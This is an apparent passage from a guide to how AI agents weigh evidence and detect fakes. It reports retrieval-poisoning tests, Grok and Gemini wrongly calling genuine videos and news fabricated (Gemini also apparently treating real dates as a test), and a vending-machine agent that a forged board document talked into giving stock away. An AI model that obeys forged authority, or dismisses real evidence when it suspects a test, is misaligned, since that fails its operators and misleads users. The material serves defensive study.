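More searching might not have been enough for GPT-5, which already took more than six actions per question. It once took 162 actions to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high search rank as a sign of truth. That is plausible, but the planted article always ranked first, so the results don't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of a false article that answers the exact question.

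The models are now old, and nobody had told them to check sources. An agent with the three-step procedure in its instructions might do much better, though Shah and Ozgur didn't test this.

### Poisoned search results

Zhan and colleagues gave their five agents claims to check, along with ten retrieved passages, and replaced one, three or five of the passages with false ones. Without false passages, 7.9% of the agents' verdicts were wrong. One false passage raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. Since a single false passage caused most of the increase, the agents can't simply have been siding with the majority.

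False passages written in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most, leading to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for gossipy ones. A plain, factual tone is therefore a poor reason for an agent to check a page less carefully. The agents also rejected true claims about twice as often when the claims used cautious wording such as "results suggest", which penalises careful sources.

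Newer models did better but were still easy to mislead. When five of the ten passages were false, their verdicts were wrong 42.5% of the time on average, ranging from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The test didn't let the agents consult other sources, so it shows how they weigh conflicting passages but not how well they would investigate them.

### State propaganda

Chatbots did much better against real propaganda. In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots and four search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers asked a neutral question and a leading one about each narrative. One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

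The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while those in Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

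The best answers traced claims to their origin. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Meta AI failed to trace a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

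The chatbots had published rebuttals to draw on, unlike the agents in the other two experiments. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give more false information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An agent investigating a new claim should expect those conditions. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which usually improves its answer.

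## Not dismissing genuine evidence as fake

An agent that looks hard for planted articles and coordinated witnesses will sometimes see them where there are none. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only about 29% of the images of real situations, and in Full Fact's trial it called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. People make the same mistake, and anyone caught on a genuine recording has a reason to encourage it.

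### What a false denial gains

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" and described two ways a guilty person can use the technology to escape blame. One is to make a fake that seems to contradict a true accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it. The other is to denounce a genuine recording as fake, which takes no skill. They predicted that this would work better as the public learned more about deepfakes, so a well-meant campaign to warn people could also help liars.

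Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read text or watched a video about an embarrassing or offensive remark that a real politician had made. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

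Against text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Against video, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, but the other three comparisons showed no clear gain.

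Calling a text report fake also won politicians more support than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but it didn't clearly beat a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The experiments therefore show that lying can increase support, but not that fear of fakes is the reason. The evidence on belief is also mixed. In the experiment that asked about it most directly, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no clear change.

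The reassuring result for video is now old. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run in early 2024 with 182 people, mostly students in Germany. Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. The politicians' average ratings for leadership ability, on a seven-point scale, were 4.1 and 4.4 after the deepfake claim and about 3.0 after the apology.

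That gap overstates the benefit of the lie, because an apology confirms the scandal and the study didn't test a plain denial or silence. The researchers estimated that the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. Participants were surprisingly doubtful even without the lie. People who had read one politician's apology still rated the clip 4.09 on average, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated".

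Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos. Participants recognised 64% of the real videos and wrongly called the other 36% AI-generated. The researchers report a bias toward assuming videos are synthetic, but their averages don't show one. Overall accuracy was 60%, which implies that participants recognised about 56% of the AI videos and so answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

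Those figures give a viewer's verdict of "AI" a likelihood ratio of 0.56/0.36, or about 1.6. An agent that finds hundreds of comments calling a video fake has therefore learned very little, especially because most of the commenters have probably read each other's comments.

### Weighing a denial

When the person in a recording says that it is AI, the agent should ask how much likelier they are to say so if it is fake than if it is genuine:

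likelihood ratio of a denial = chance of the denial if the recording is fake / chance of the denial if it is genuine

An innocent person will nearly always deny a fake recording, but a guilty person with a job to lose will often deny a genuine one too, so a denial often barely changes the odds that the recording is fake.

In the finance-chief case, the probability that the chief made the admission was about 80% after the former employee's account. Suppose the buyer now asks the chief, who says the clip is AI-generated. If a chief who never made the admission would say this 95% of the time, and one who did would say it 80% of the time, the first is about 1.2 times as likely to say it as the second. The chief's answer therefore lowers the probability from 80% to 77%.

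With the same figures, a refusal to comment would be stronger evidence than the denial. Only 5% of innocent chiefs would fail to deny the clip, compared with 20% of guilty ones, so a refusal would multiply the odds of guilt by four and raise the probability to 94%. However, lawyers often tell both innocent and guilty clients to say nothing, which would bring the ratio of those two rates closer to 1 and make a refusal weaker evidence.

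A denial is much stronger evidence if it contains something the agent can check. Suppose the chief says they were having an operation on the afternoon of the meeting, and the hospital confirms it. If 30% of innocent chiefs and 2% of guilty ones could produce a confirmed alibi like this, the ratio would be 15 and the probability would fall to about 21%. Nearly all of that change is due to the hospital's records, not the chief's word.

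When the accused says "anyone can fake a video these days," the agent learns nothing new, because its estimate of *f* already allows for fakes. Lowering the probability that the recording is genuine again would count the same doubt twice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures this doubt as the liar's dividend, defined as one minus the probability that a recording is genuine, given the checks it has passed. Once most genuine recordings are signed, the dividend is zero for signed recordings but rises for unsigned ones. Widespread signing would therefore protect people whose cameras sign their recordings but make everyone else's recordings easier to deny.

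In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) proposes a rule for the International Criminal Court that would suit agents too. A party that wants the court to examine a recording more closely must give a concrete reason to suspect that recording, such as a manifest that conflicts with the stated origin. The reason leads to a closer examination but isn't itself grounds for rejecting the recording. If the party gives no such reason, that doesn't prove the recording is genuine, and the court shouldn't hold the failure against a party that couldn't see the original file.

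Criminal courts' requirement for a concrete reason to doubt evidence is useful for an agent, because it stops a vague worry about AI from counting against every recording equally. But an agent shouldn't copy everything about a criminal court, which has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts.

### The videos of Benjamin Netanyahu

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, many people on X came to believe that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. According to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), the rumour grew from a blurry frame of a genuine video in which the bulge of his palm looked like a sixth finger. Fact-checkers quickly explained this, but Grok told users that the video was AI-generated and cited the extra finger as evidence.

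Netanyahu's team then released a video from a café in which he held up his hands. Viewers objected that the coffee didn't move and that a pocket seemed to jump, and Grok also called this video a deepfake. When a third video was filmed outdoors, viewers complained that a ring disappeared in some frames. Grok also dismissed a clip of Netanyahu with the American ambassador as "satirical AI-generated content", according to NDTV (2026).

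Three expert teams examined the café video and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. They attributed the smooth skin and blurred background to a phone's portrait mode, and some odd pixels around the cup to the contrast with Netanyahu's jacket. PolitiFact (2026) used a simpler method, matching the beams and shelves to those in a September 2025 video of the café and noting that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit.

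Searching a video frame by frame for something odd is a bad test because it usually finds something, even in genuine footage. A one-minute video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. If one in 1,000 frames of genuine footage looked strange, and these frames occurred at random, about 78% of genuine one-minute videos would contain at least one. An agent that finds a strange frame should check how often compressed genuine footage contains one, and look for a second recording of the same event.

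Even a fake video wouldn't have shown that Netanyahu was dead, since politicians' staff can use AI while the politician is alive.

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok made a similar mistake that month, labelling a real photograph of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as AI-generated.

### Models that reject recent news

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 just before its release and couldn't get it to accept that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles, pictures and Wikipedia entries. Gemini replied that he had generated them with AI and listed supposed giveaways, including small details in the thumbnails of a Google image search. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off, and once he turned it on, Gemini accepted the date. He thought he might have had an early version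 with out-of-date instructions, so the released model may have behaved better.

The invented giveaways are the most worrying part of this story. The articles were real, so Gemini can't have found signs of forgery in them. It apparently decided they were fake first and then produced reasons to fit. A user who saw only the list of giveaways might have mistaken it for a forensic analysis.

A more public failure followed on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, hours after US forces had captured Maduro, WIRED asked four free AI services why the United States had done it. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports the answers:

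| Service | Answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied that the capture had happened and blamed misinformation and sensational headlines |
| Perplexity | Denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation |
| Claude | Had no information about it at first, then searched and reported it with ten sources |
| Gemini | Reported it with 15 sources |

WIRED called the denials expected behaviour, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024. But Claude and Gemini also had cutoffs about a year before the capture, and both got the answer right by searching.

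The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026) makes the same case from a second test. On 5 January the centre asked ChatGPT WIRED's question, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article concludes that the failure came from how ChatGPT decides when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so companies automatically route only some questions to search, and they don't disclose how the routing works.

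The second test is weaker evidence than the comparison between services. Marcus (2026), in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, found that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem within hours, so the answer on 5 January may have been correct because of that fix rather than because of inconsistent routing. Either way, CJR is right that a company that advertises live search shouldn't expect users to guess when the search is off.

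### Three causes

Some of these errors happen because a model treats the end of its training data as the present. Training data that ends before 2026 would contain no report of Maduro's capture that year whether or not it happened, so the missing report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence against the capture.

A model may also dismiss genuine evidence because it suspects it is being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 3 edited a newsletter about recent events in AI. Its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its written reasoning it treated the date as fictional and the newsletter as a story. Access to search doesn't always prevent this. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but in its reasoning it described the search results as signs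 of satire or an alternate reality.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a poor basis for action, even when it is reasonable. An agent that assumes it is in a test may ignore a genuine warning in an emergency, and it would lose almost nothing by treating a test as real.

The third cause is training or instructions meant to make a model resist deception. Some users have guessed that Gemini's doubts are a side effect of training it to ignore hidden commands on web pages, but nobody outside Google has shown this. Perplexity's error is better documented. The question about Maduro was an honest one about real news, but the company told WIRED that its system had classified it as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. Instructions to watch for fakes can also make a model doubt everything.

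These causes need different fixes. If the error disappears when a developer supplies the date and a working search tool, the model was probably relying on outdated knowledge. If the error remains, the developer can check whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested, and try the same question without the warnings about deception.

### How an agent can avoid the error

The agent should check the current date before it judges anything recent. The software that runs it can take the date from the system clock and show it beside the model's training cutoff. On the morning of the capture, this would have shown ChatGPT a gap of 15 months. A gap of this size is normal, and many surprising events happen in that time.

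An agent that is surprised should then search. Since models sometimes skip searches they need, the software should require one whenever a question concerns events after the model's training cutoff. If the search tool is off or broken, the agent has to say that it can't check. Even without a search, Karpathy's articles and pictures would have been much better evidence than Gemini's memory, because forging them all to win an argument about the date would have taken a lot of work for very little gain.

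The agent needs positive evidence of fabrication before it calls a recording fake, such as an AI watermark, a creator who can show how they made it, or the original it was edited from. How much evidence it needs depends on the source. Tal Hagin told Chowdhury that showing that a video from an official government account is AI-generated takes a completely different level of proof than showing the same for a random TikTok video.

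This is consistent with the finance-chief calculation, in which an anonymous clip was probably fake before anyone had found anything wrong with it. An agent can report that probability, but it has to explain that most clips arriving this way would be fakes and that it has not found this one to be fake. The difference matters to someone who sent a genuine recording, because further evidence can easily overturn a judgement based only on clips in general.

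The agent should also write down in advance what would change its mind. People who doubted the Netanyahu videos objected first to the fingers, then to the coffee, then to the ring, and never reconsidered after each objection failed. An agent checking the café video could have decided beforehand to accept it if the room matched older footage and somebody outside the prime minister's office had pictures of the visit. PolitiFact found both. Without such a test, an agent can treat every new piece of evidence as part of the deception, as Gemini did with Karpathy's articles.

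Finally, the agent needs to distinguish "unverified" from "false" in its notes as well as in its answer, since a later step may use only the label.

| What the agent has found | What it can report |
|---|---|
| Nothing that settles the matter | Unverified, with a list of what it checked |
| Only that most items from this channel are fake | Probably fake, judging by where it came from |
| Strong evidence that somebody fabricated the recording | Fake, with the evidence; the event may still be real |
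| Strong evidence that the event didn't happen | The claim is false, even if the recording is genuine footage of something else |

On the morning of 3 January, ChatGPT belonged in the first row if it hadn't searched. It could truthfully have said that its information ended in September 2024 and that it hadn't checked the news.

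## Deciding whether to act, keep checking or hand over

"Unverified" and "probably fake" describe what an agent believes, but the agent still has to decide what to do. In the finance-chief case, it has run the detector and heard from the former employee, but nobody has asked the chief yet. The agent thinks there is about an 80% chance that the chief made the admission, which is enough for some steps and far too little for others.

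### How sure the agent needs to be

Suppose the agent is considering whether to tell the seller's board that its finance chief has confessed. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *c* the cost of acting if it is false, and *b* the cost of failing to act if it is true. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × *b*. Acting is cheaper when:

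(1 − *p*) × *c* < *p* × *b*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*)

A false accusation could end both the chief's career and the deal, so its harm might be rated 9. The harm of wrongly staying silent might be only 1, because the buyer's accountants will look at the revenue before anyone signs. The threshold is then 9/10, or 90%, so 80% is not enough. In 1,000 cases like this one, accusing the chief every time would produce 200 false accusations, for a total harm of 1,800, while staying silent every time would miss 800 real admissions, for a total harm of 800.

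Other steps have other thresholds. The costs below are illustrative.

| Step | Cost if the chief never said it (*c*) | Cost of not taking the step if the chief did (*b*) | Threshold | Is 80% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the board that the chief confessed | 9 | 1 | 90% | No |
| Postpone signing by a week | 2 | 1 | 67% | Yes |
| Have accountants recheck the revenue | 1 | 24 | 4% | Yes |

The recheck was already worthwhile at 5.8%, when the agent had only the anonymous clip. An agent that waited until it believed the clip would have started much too late.

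Nobody can measure exactly how bad each mistake would be, but the agent can work backwards from its probability. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so an accusation makes sense only if making a false one would be less than four times as bad as failing to make a true one. The buyer can probably judge whether it would be. The agent should include the harm to the chief in *c*, even though the chief isn't its client.

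### When another check is worth its price

A check is useful only if at least one possible result would change the decision. If the odds are 4 to 1 and an accusation requires odds of 9 to 1, the agent needs a result with a likelihood ratio above 2.25. A fourth website discussing the clip has a ratio of 1, so reading it would waste time.

The outside auditor's records are more promising. Suppose that 60% of chiefs who made such an admission would have emailed the auditor that afternoon about correcting the revenue, and that 5% of the others would have sent a similar email anyway. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

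| Result | Chief said it | Chief didn't | Probability | Cheaper choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor has the email | 480 | 10 | 98% | Tell the board | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| The auditor has no such email | 320 | 190 | 63% | Stay silent | 320 × 1 = 320 |

The check reduces the total cost of mistakes from 800 to 410, saving 0.39 units per case. If one unit is £100,000, the check is worth up to £39,000 per case.

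The same reasoning shows when to stop checking. Once the auditor has found the email, the expected cost of acting is only about 0.18, or £18,000, so even a perfect further check would be worth no more than that. Against that value, the agent should weigh any delay, the risk of warning somebody who could destroy records, and the demand on other people's time. An auditor is unlikely to discuss a client with a stranger's software, so somebody at the buyer would have to ask, probably with the seller's permission.

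### Models that act without becoming more certain

An agent may recognise that it can't know something and still act as if it could. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody could reliably answer, mostly about prices, such as whether Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Each model played an analyst's assistant and could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Any answer counted as a commitment.

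In the main experiment, Aggarwal gave the models different panels of market data for the same 24 combinations of asset and date. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a thin panel, which had the price, its recent change and two indicators, and in 37.6% with a full panel of genuine data. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with figures from another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other, the models committed in 36.8% of cases.

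Real and fabricated panels had the same effect, which isn't surprising because the models had no way to spot the fabrication and the real numbers couldn't predict the price either. In a separate, more revealing test on 40 cases, commitment rose from 6.5% with no data to 54.0% with a full panel, but the average distance of the models' stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. The panel made the models much more willing to answer while barely changing their estimates. A panel for a different asset lowered commitment to 3.5%, so not just any data had this effect.

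The averages hide large differences between models. This table includes a version in which Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators but left the prices genuine.

| Model | Thin panel | Full genuine panel | Fabricated indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

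Almost all of the effect came from these three models, which share a developer. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed at least 88% of the time whatever they saw. Four models never committed, although one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. The effect was weak in the remaining two.

The broad definition of commitment is a more serious limit. If Aggarwal had counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the 54.0% figure would have been 7.5%. Most of the "commitments" were therefore answers such as 45% or 55%, which a client could reasonably read as "nobody knows". The models also didn't trade, so the experiment shows that they were willing to give forecasts but not that they would spend money on them.

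When Aggarwal told the models to decide, before acting, whether a question was knowable, commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on questions that the data could answer. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. A developer can therefore have an agent write down what would settle a question before it chooses between acting, searching and declining. The auditor's records might settle the finance-chief case, for example, but no search can reveal next month's Bitcoin price.

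The agent also needs room to reason. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, after which it did not commit in any of the 40 original cases. But when the required format didn't allow reasoning, one variant of the model gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable crypto and weather questions. A form with only a yes-or-no box could cause the same problem in an agent that otherwise behaves well.

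Knowing when not to act is also hard in more ordinary tasks. Aggarwal cites AgentAbstain, a test that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with similar ones it should leave alone. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% on these pairs.

### Irreversible steps and accusations

An agent that postpones a signing can reverse the decision the next morning, but it can't recall money from a thief's account, and a retraction rarely undoes an accusation of fraud. Because a mistaken transfer or accusation does so much harm, the threshold for acting may be higher than any probability the agent can justify.

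Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood the whole case, perhaps because a forger controls the records it relied on, and that the claim would then be only 50% likely. Even if the rest of its analysis were certain, the probability could not exceed:

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%

If acting wrongly would be more than 99 times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the agent can never justify acting alone. Reading more of the same records won't help. The agent needs to confirm the claim through a second channel, one that the supplier of the evidence doesn't control, and it needs a person who can question the analysis and take responsibility for the decision.

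A person's approval isn't enough without confirmation through a second channel. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explaining why, and the fabrication became public only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It is unclear whether AI made the recording, and there is no public sign that forensic analysts exposed it. The authority of the people involved to stop the case didn't help while they trusted the informant.

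An agent that hands over a decision should hand over the original files too, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will probably repeat its mistakes. The agent should also hand over only the decisions that need a person, because a manager who gets 50 a day will soon approve them without reading them.

### The forged board documents

Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025; republished by To Vima) is a first-hand account of an agent that needed a second channel. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had put Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of snack sales in the newspaper's office. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and talked to staff over Slack.

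The reporter Katherine Long needed more than 140 messages to persuade the first version of Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and that it should stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

Anthropic then supplied a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent named Seymour Cash to act as chief executive. Long came back with a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement", along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve things and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free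 again.

The document came from a customer who wanted free snacks, and it removed the one agent whose job was to refuse. For those reasons, a more convincing forgery would have deserved no more trust than this one, which Stern thought was obviously AI-generated. Seymour couldn't independently confirm the document, because all it knew about the board meeting came from Claudius, which had heard about it from Long. A message to Andon Labs, which had set up the business, could have settled the matter, and selling crisps at the normal price for another hour would have done almost no harm.

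Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) had filled up. They also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use. Both could have contributed, but this explanation is a guess because nobody tried the same forgery on a fresh copy. Whatever the cause, a developer can guard against this attack with a fixed rule that the agent won't accept a document's change to who is in charge until somebody confirms the change through contact details the agent already had.

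### How courts decide under doubt

Courts use different thresholds of evidence for different steps. To put a recording before a jury in a US federal court, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party says it is. To win a civil case, the party usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Criminal courts demand much more. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *c* is ten times *b*, as in Blackstone's ratio, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

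Hansen's *Deepfakes May Be Fiction, But They Carry Real Evidentiary Risks In Court* summarises recent state cases on whether a jury should see a recording. In Mooney v. State (2024), Maryland's Supreme Court held that a party can authenticate a video by combining testimony with circumstantial evidence, and that the witness needn't have personal knowledge of everything in it. In State v. Amyda (2026), an Iowa appeals court accepted a video because the victim recognised her body, clothes and room. The defendant called it a deepfake but offered nothing to support that.

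New York's highest court was stricter in Matter of M.S. The original camera feed was unavailable, and nobody could explain a significant part of the clips' chain of custody, the record of who had held the clips and what each person had done with them. The court found the foundation for the clips inadequate. It noted that deepfakes make it risky to rely only on details that match real life, because a forger can copy real people and places.

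The three decisions are compatible. A familiar room in a video is good evidence when a victim recognises it and nobody has given a reason to doubt the video. It is much weaker evidence when the original is missing and people with an interest in the case could have altered the copy. An agent can likewise accept the usual supporting evidence for an ordinary recording, and ask for the original when part of the recording's history is missing.

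US federal judges have drafted rules for AI evidence but haven't adopted them. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes two drafts. One, Rule 707, would require proof that the output of an acknowledged AI system is reliable when no expert presents it. The committee revised the rule after public comments but decided in May not to publish the new version yet. The rule can't take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

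The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. A party that calls a recording AI-made would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the scene wouldn't ordinarily be enough to meet that standard, because a deepfake could fool the witness too.

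The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have dealt with deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. This low count is weak evidence that fakes are rare in court, since judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. Rule-makers learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

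Canada has chosen guidance over new rules. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that judges there shouldn't accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. They should decide from the rest of the evidence.

Diamantis and colleagues are optimistic. They argue that perfect fakes pose the same challenge as oral testimony, paintings and early photographs, which people could also falsify. Their main safeguard is a trial in which each side attacks the other's evidence and jurors learn where a recording came from.

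Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a challenge to the current system from three scholars at Florida State University. They point out that the rules are based on the assumption that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, or at least recognise the limits of their judgement. This is a strong objection to letting jurors decide by watching a clip, but a weaker one to the argument of Diamantis and colleagues, who already assume that nobody can see a difference and rely on context instead.

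Their safeguard is harder to copy, because an agent working alone has no opponent. Before recommending an accusation, the agent should get somebody to argue the other side, such as a colleague of the user or a second agent with access to the original files. The accused should also have a chance to answer. In the finance-chief case, the buyer should secure the relevant records before putting the specific allegation to the chief.

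### Writing the report

The agent's final report should let the buyer see which parts rest on evidence and which on judgement. "A former employee described the admission" is something the agent observed. "The chief made the admission" is an inference from it. The probability belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion, because another person or agent may copy that sentence and nothing else. The agent should also give its starting estimate, so that a reader who disagrees with it can redo the calculation. For the finance chief, the report could look like this:

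> There is about an 80% chance that the finance chief admitted that the company booked revenue before earning it, which is not enough to justify an accusation. An anonymous sender supplied an audio clip in which a voice like the chief's makes the admission. The file has no signed history or AI watermark, and one detector did not flag it. A former employee who attended the meeting described the same admission. Three websites and a current employee also discussed the clip, but they know only what is in it. I estimate that the clip itself has about a 76% chance of being genuine. The overall estimate starts from 2%, and the evidence is about 200 times as likely if the chief made the admission as if not. Starting from 10% would give about 96%. The least certain input is how often somebody would send a convincing fake. If fakes are twice as common as I assumed, the 80% falls to about 68%. I have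 not checked whether the former employee had any part in making the clip, what the outside auditor's records show, how the chief responds, or whether the company really did book revenue early. An email to the auditor that afternoon about correcting the revenue would raise the estimate to about 98%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 63%. A bare denial from the chief would lower it to about 77%, and a confirmed alibi to about 21%. If the former employee might have made the clip, the estimate could be below 50%. I recommend having accountants recheck the revenue now and postponing signing by a week. Before anyone approaches the chief or the seller's board, somebody at the buyer should ask the auditor about the email, using contact details from an independent source.

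## Testing an agent's judgement of evidence

One careful-looking report, such as the one on the finance chief, isn't enough to tell whether an agent weighs evidence well. The agent might have reached 80% by luck, and the truth about the chief may never be known. A developer needs many cases with known answers, chosen so that an agent can't score well by always believing or always doubting. Several experiments in earlier sections didn't meet this standard because they contained only fakes.

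### Changing one thing at a time

The most useful test item is a pair of cases that differ only in whether the evidence is sound. A developer could write two versions of the finance-chief file, both with the anonymous clip and the former employee's account. In one version, the building's entry log shows that the employee attended the meeting, and in the other it shows that they were never in the building that day. An agent that weighs evidence well should give the admission a much lower probability in the second version. If it gives the same probability in both, the log did not affect its judgement, even if its report mentions the log.

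When a test pairs a genuine recording with a synthetic one, the agent has to be able to find a difference between them. If the two clips sound identical and nothing else in the files distinguishes them, the evidence justifies the same answer for both, and an agent that labels both correctly has only been lucky.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, extended the idea to sets of four versions of each question. They prepared 1,000 questions on subjects such as science, maths and workplace rules. Each question appeared once alone, once with material pointing to a wrong answer, once with similar material pointing to the right answer, and once with irrelevant material. The added material might be a search snippet or a note from an answer key.

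The researchers then counted how often misleading material led a model to a wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without added material. This happened on 10.5% of these questions for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. The versions with correct material would show whether a model was ignoring everything added.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also including cases with too little evidence to support an answer. It suggests varying the persuasiveness of a claim's wording independently of its source's authority. Otherwise, a model that follows confident writing could look like one that follows good sources.

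A strict way to score pairs is to give credit only when the agent judges both versions correctly, so an agent that calls everything fake scores zero. *SciLens* (2026) describes software for checking scientific claims. On claims about tables, the software scored 81.7 on a standard measure that counts items one at a time, but it judged both items correctly in only 67.4% of pairs.

### A score that constant doubt can't win

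Like balanced accuracy, Youden's J isn't distorted when a test contains many more fakes than genuine items:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here, sensitivity is the share of fakes the agent rejects, and specificity is the share of genuine items it accepts. A perfect agent scores 1. The table compares four hypothetical agents on a test where 90% of the items are fake.

| Agent | Fakes rejected | Genuine items accepted | Overall accuracy | J |
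|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always doubts | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Always believes | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Very suspicious | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 0.35 |
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

The agent that always doubts has the highest accuracy, although it never looks at the evidence. Its J score is the same as that of the agent that believes everything.

A developer should still publish both error rates, because agents with opposite faults can have similar J values. In Wang and colleagues' image test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected most of the genuine situations and had a J of 0.25, while GLM-4.6V accepted most of the false ones and had a J of 0.20.

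J also treats the two errors as equally bad. If an agent makes payments, its developer may want to weight each error by its cost instead.

If an agent can answer "unverified", its developer should count two more kinds of error. The first is answering "unverified" when the file contains enough evidence to decide, which doesn't help a person with a genuine recording. The second is giving a firm verdict when the file doesn't contain enough evidence.

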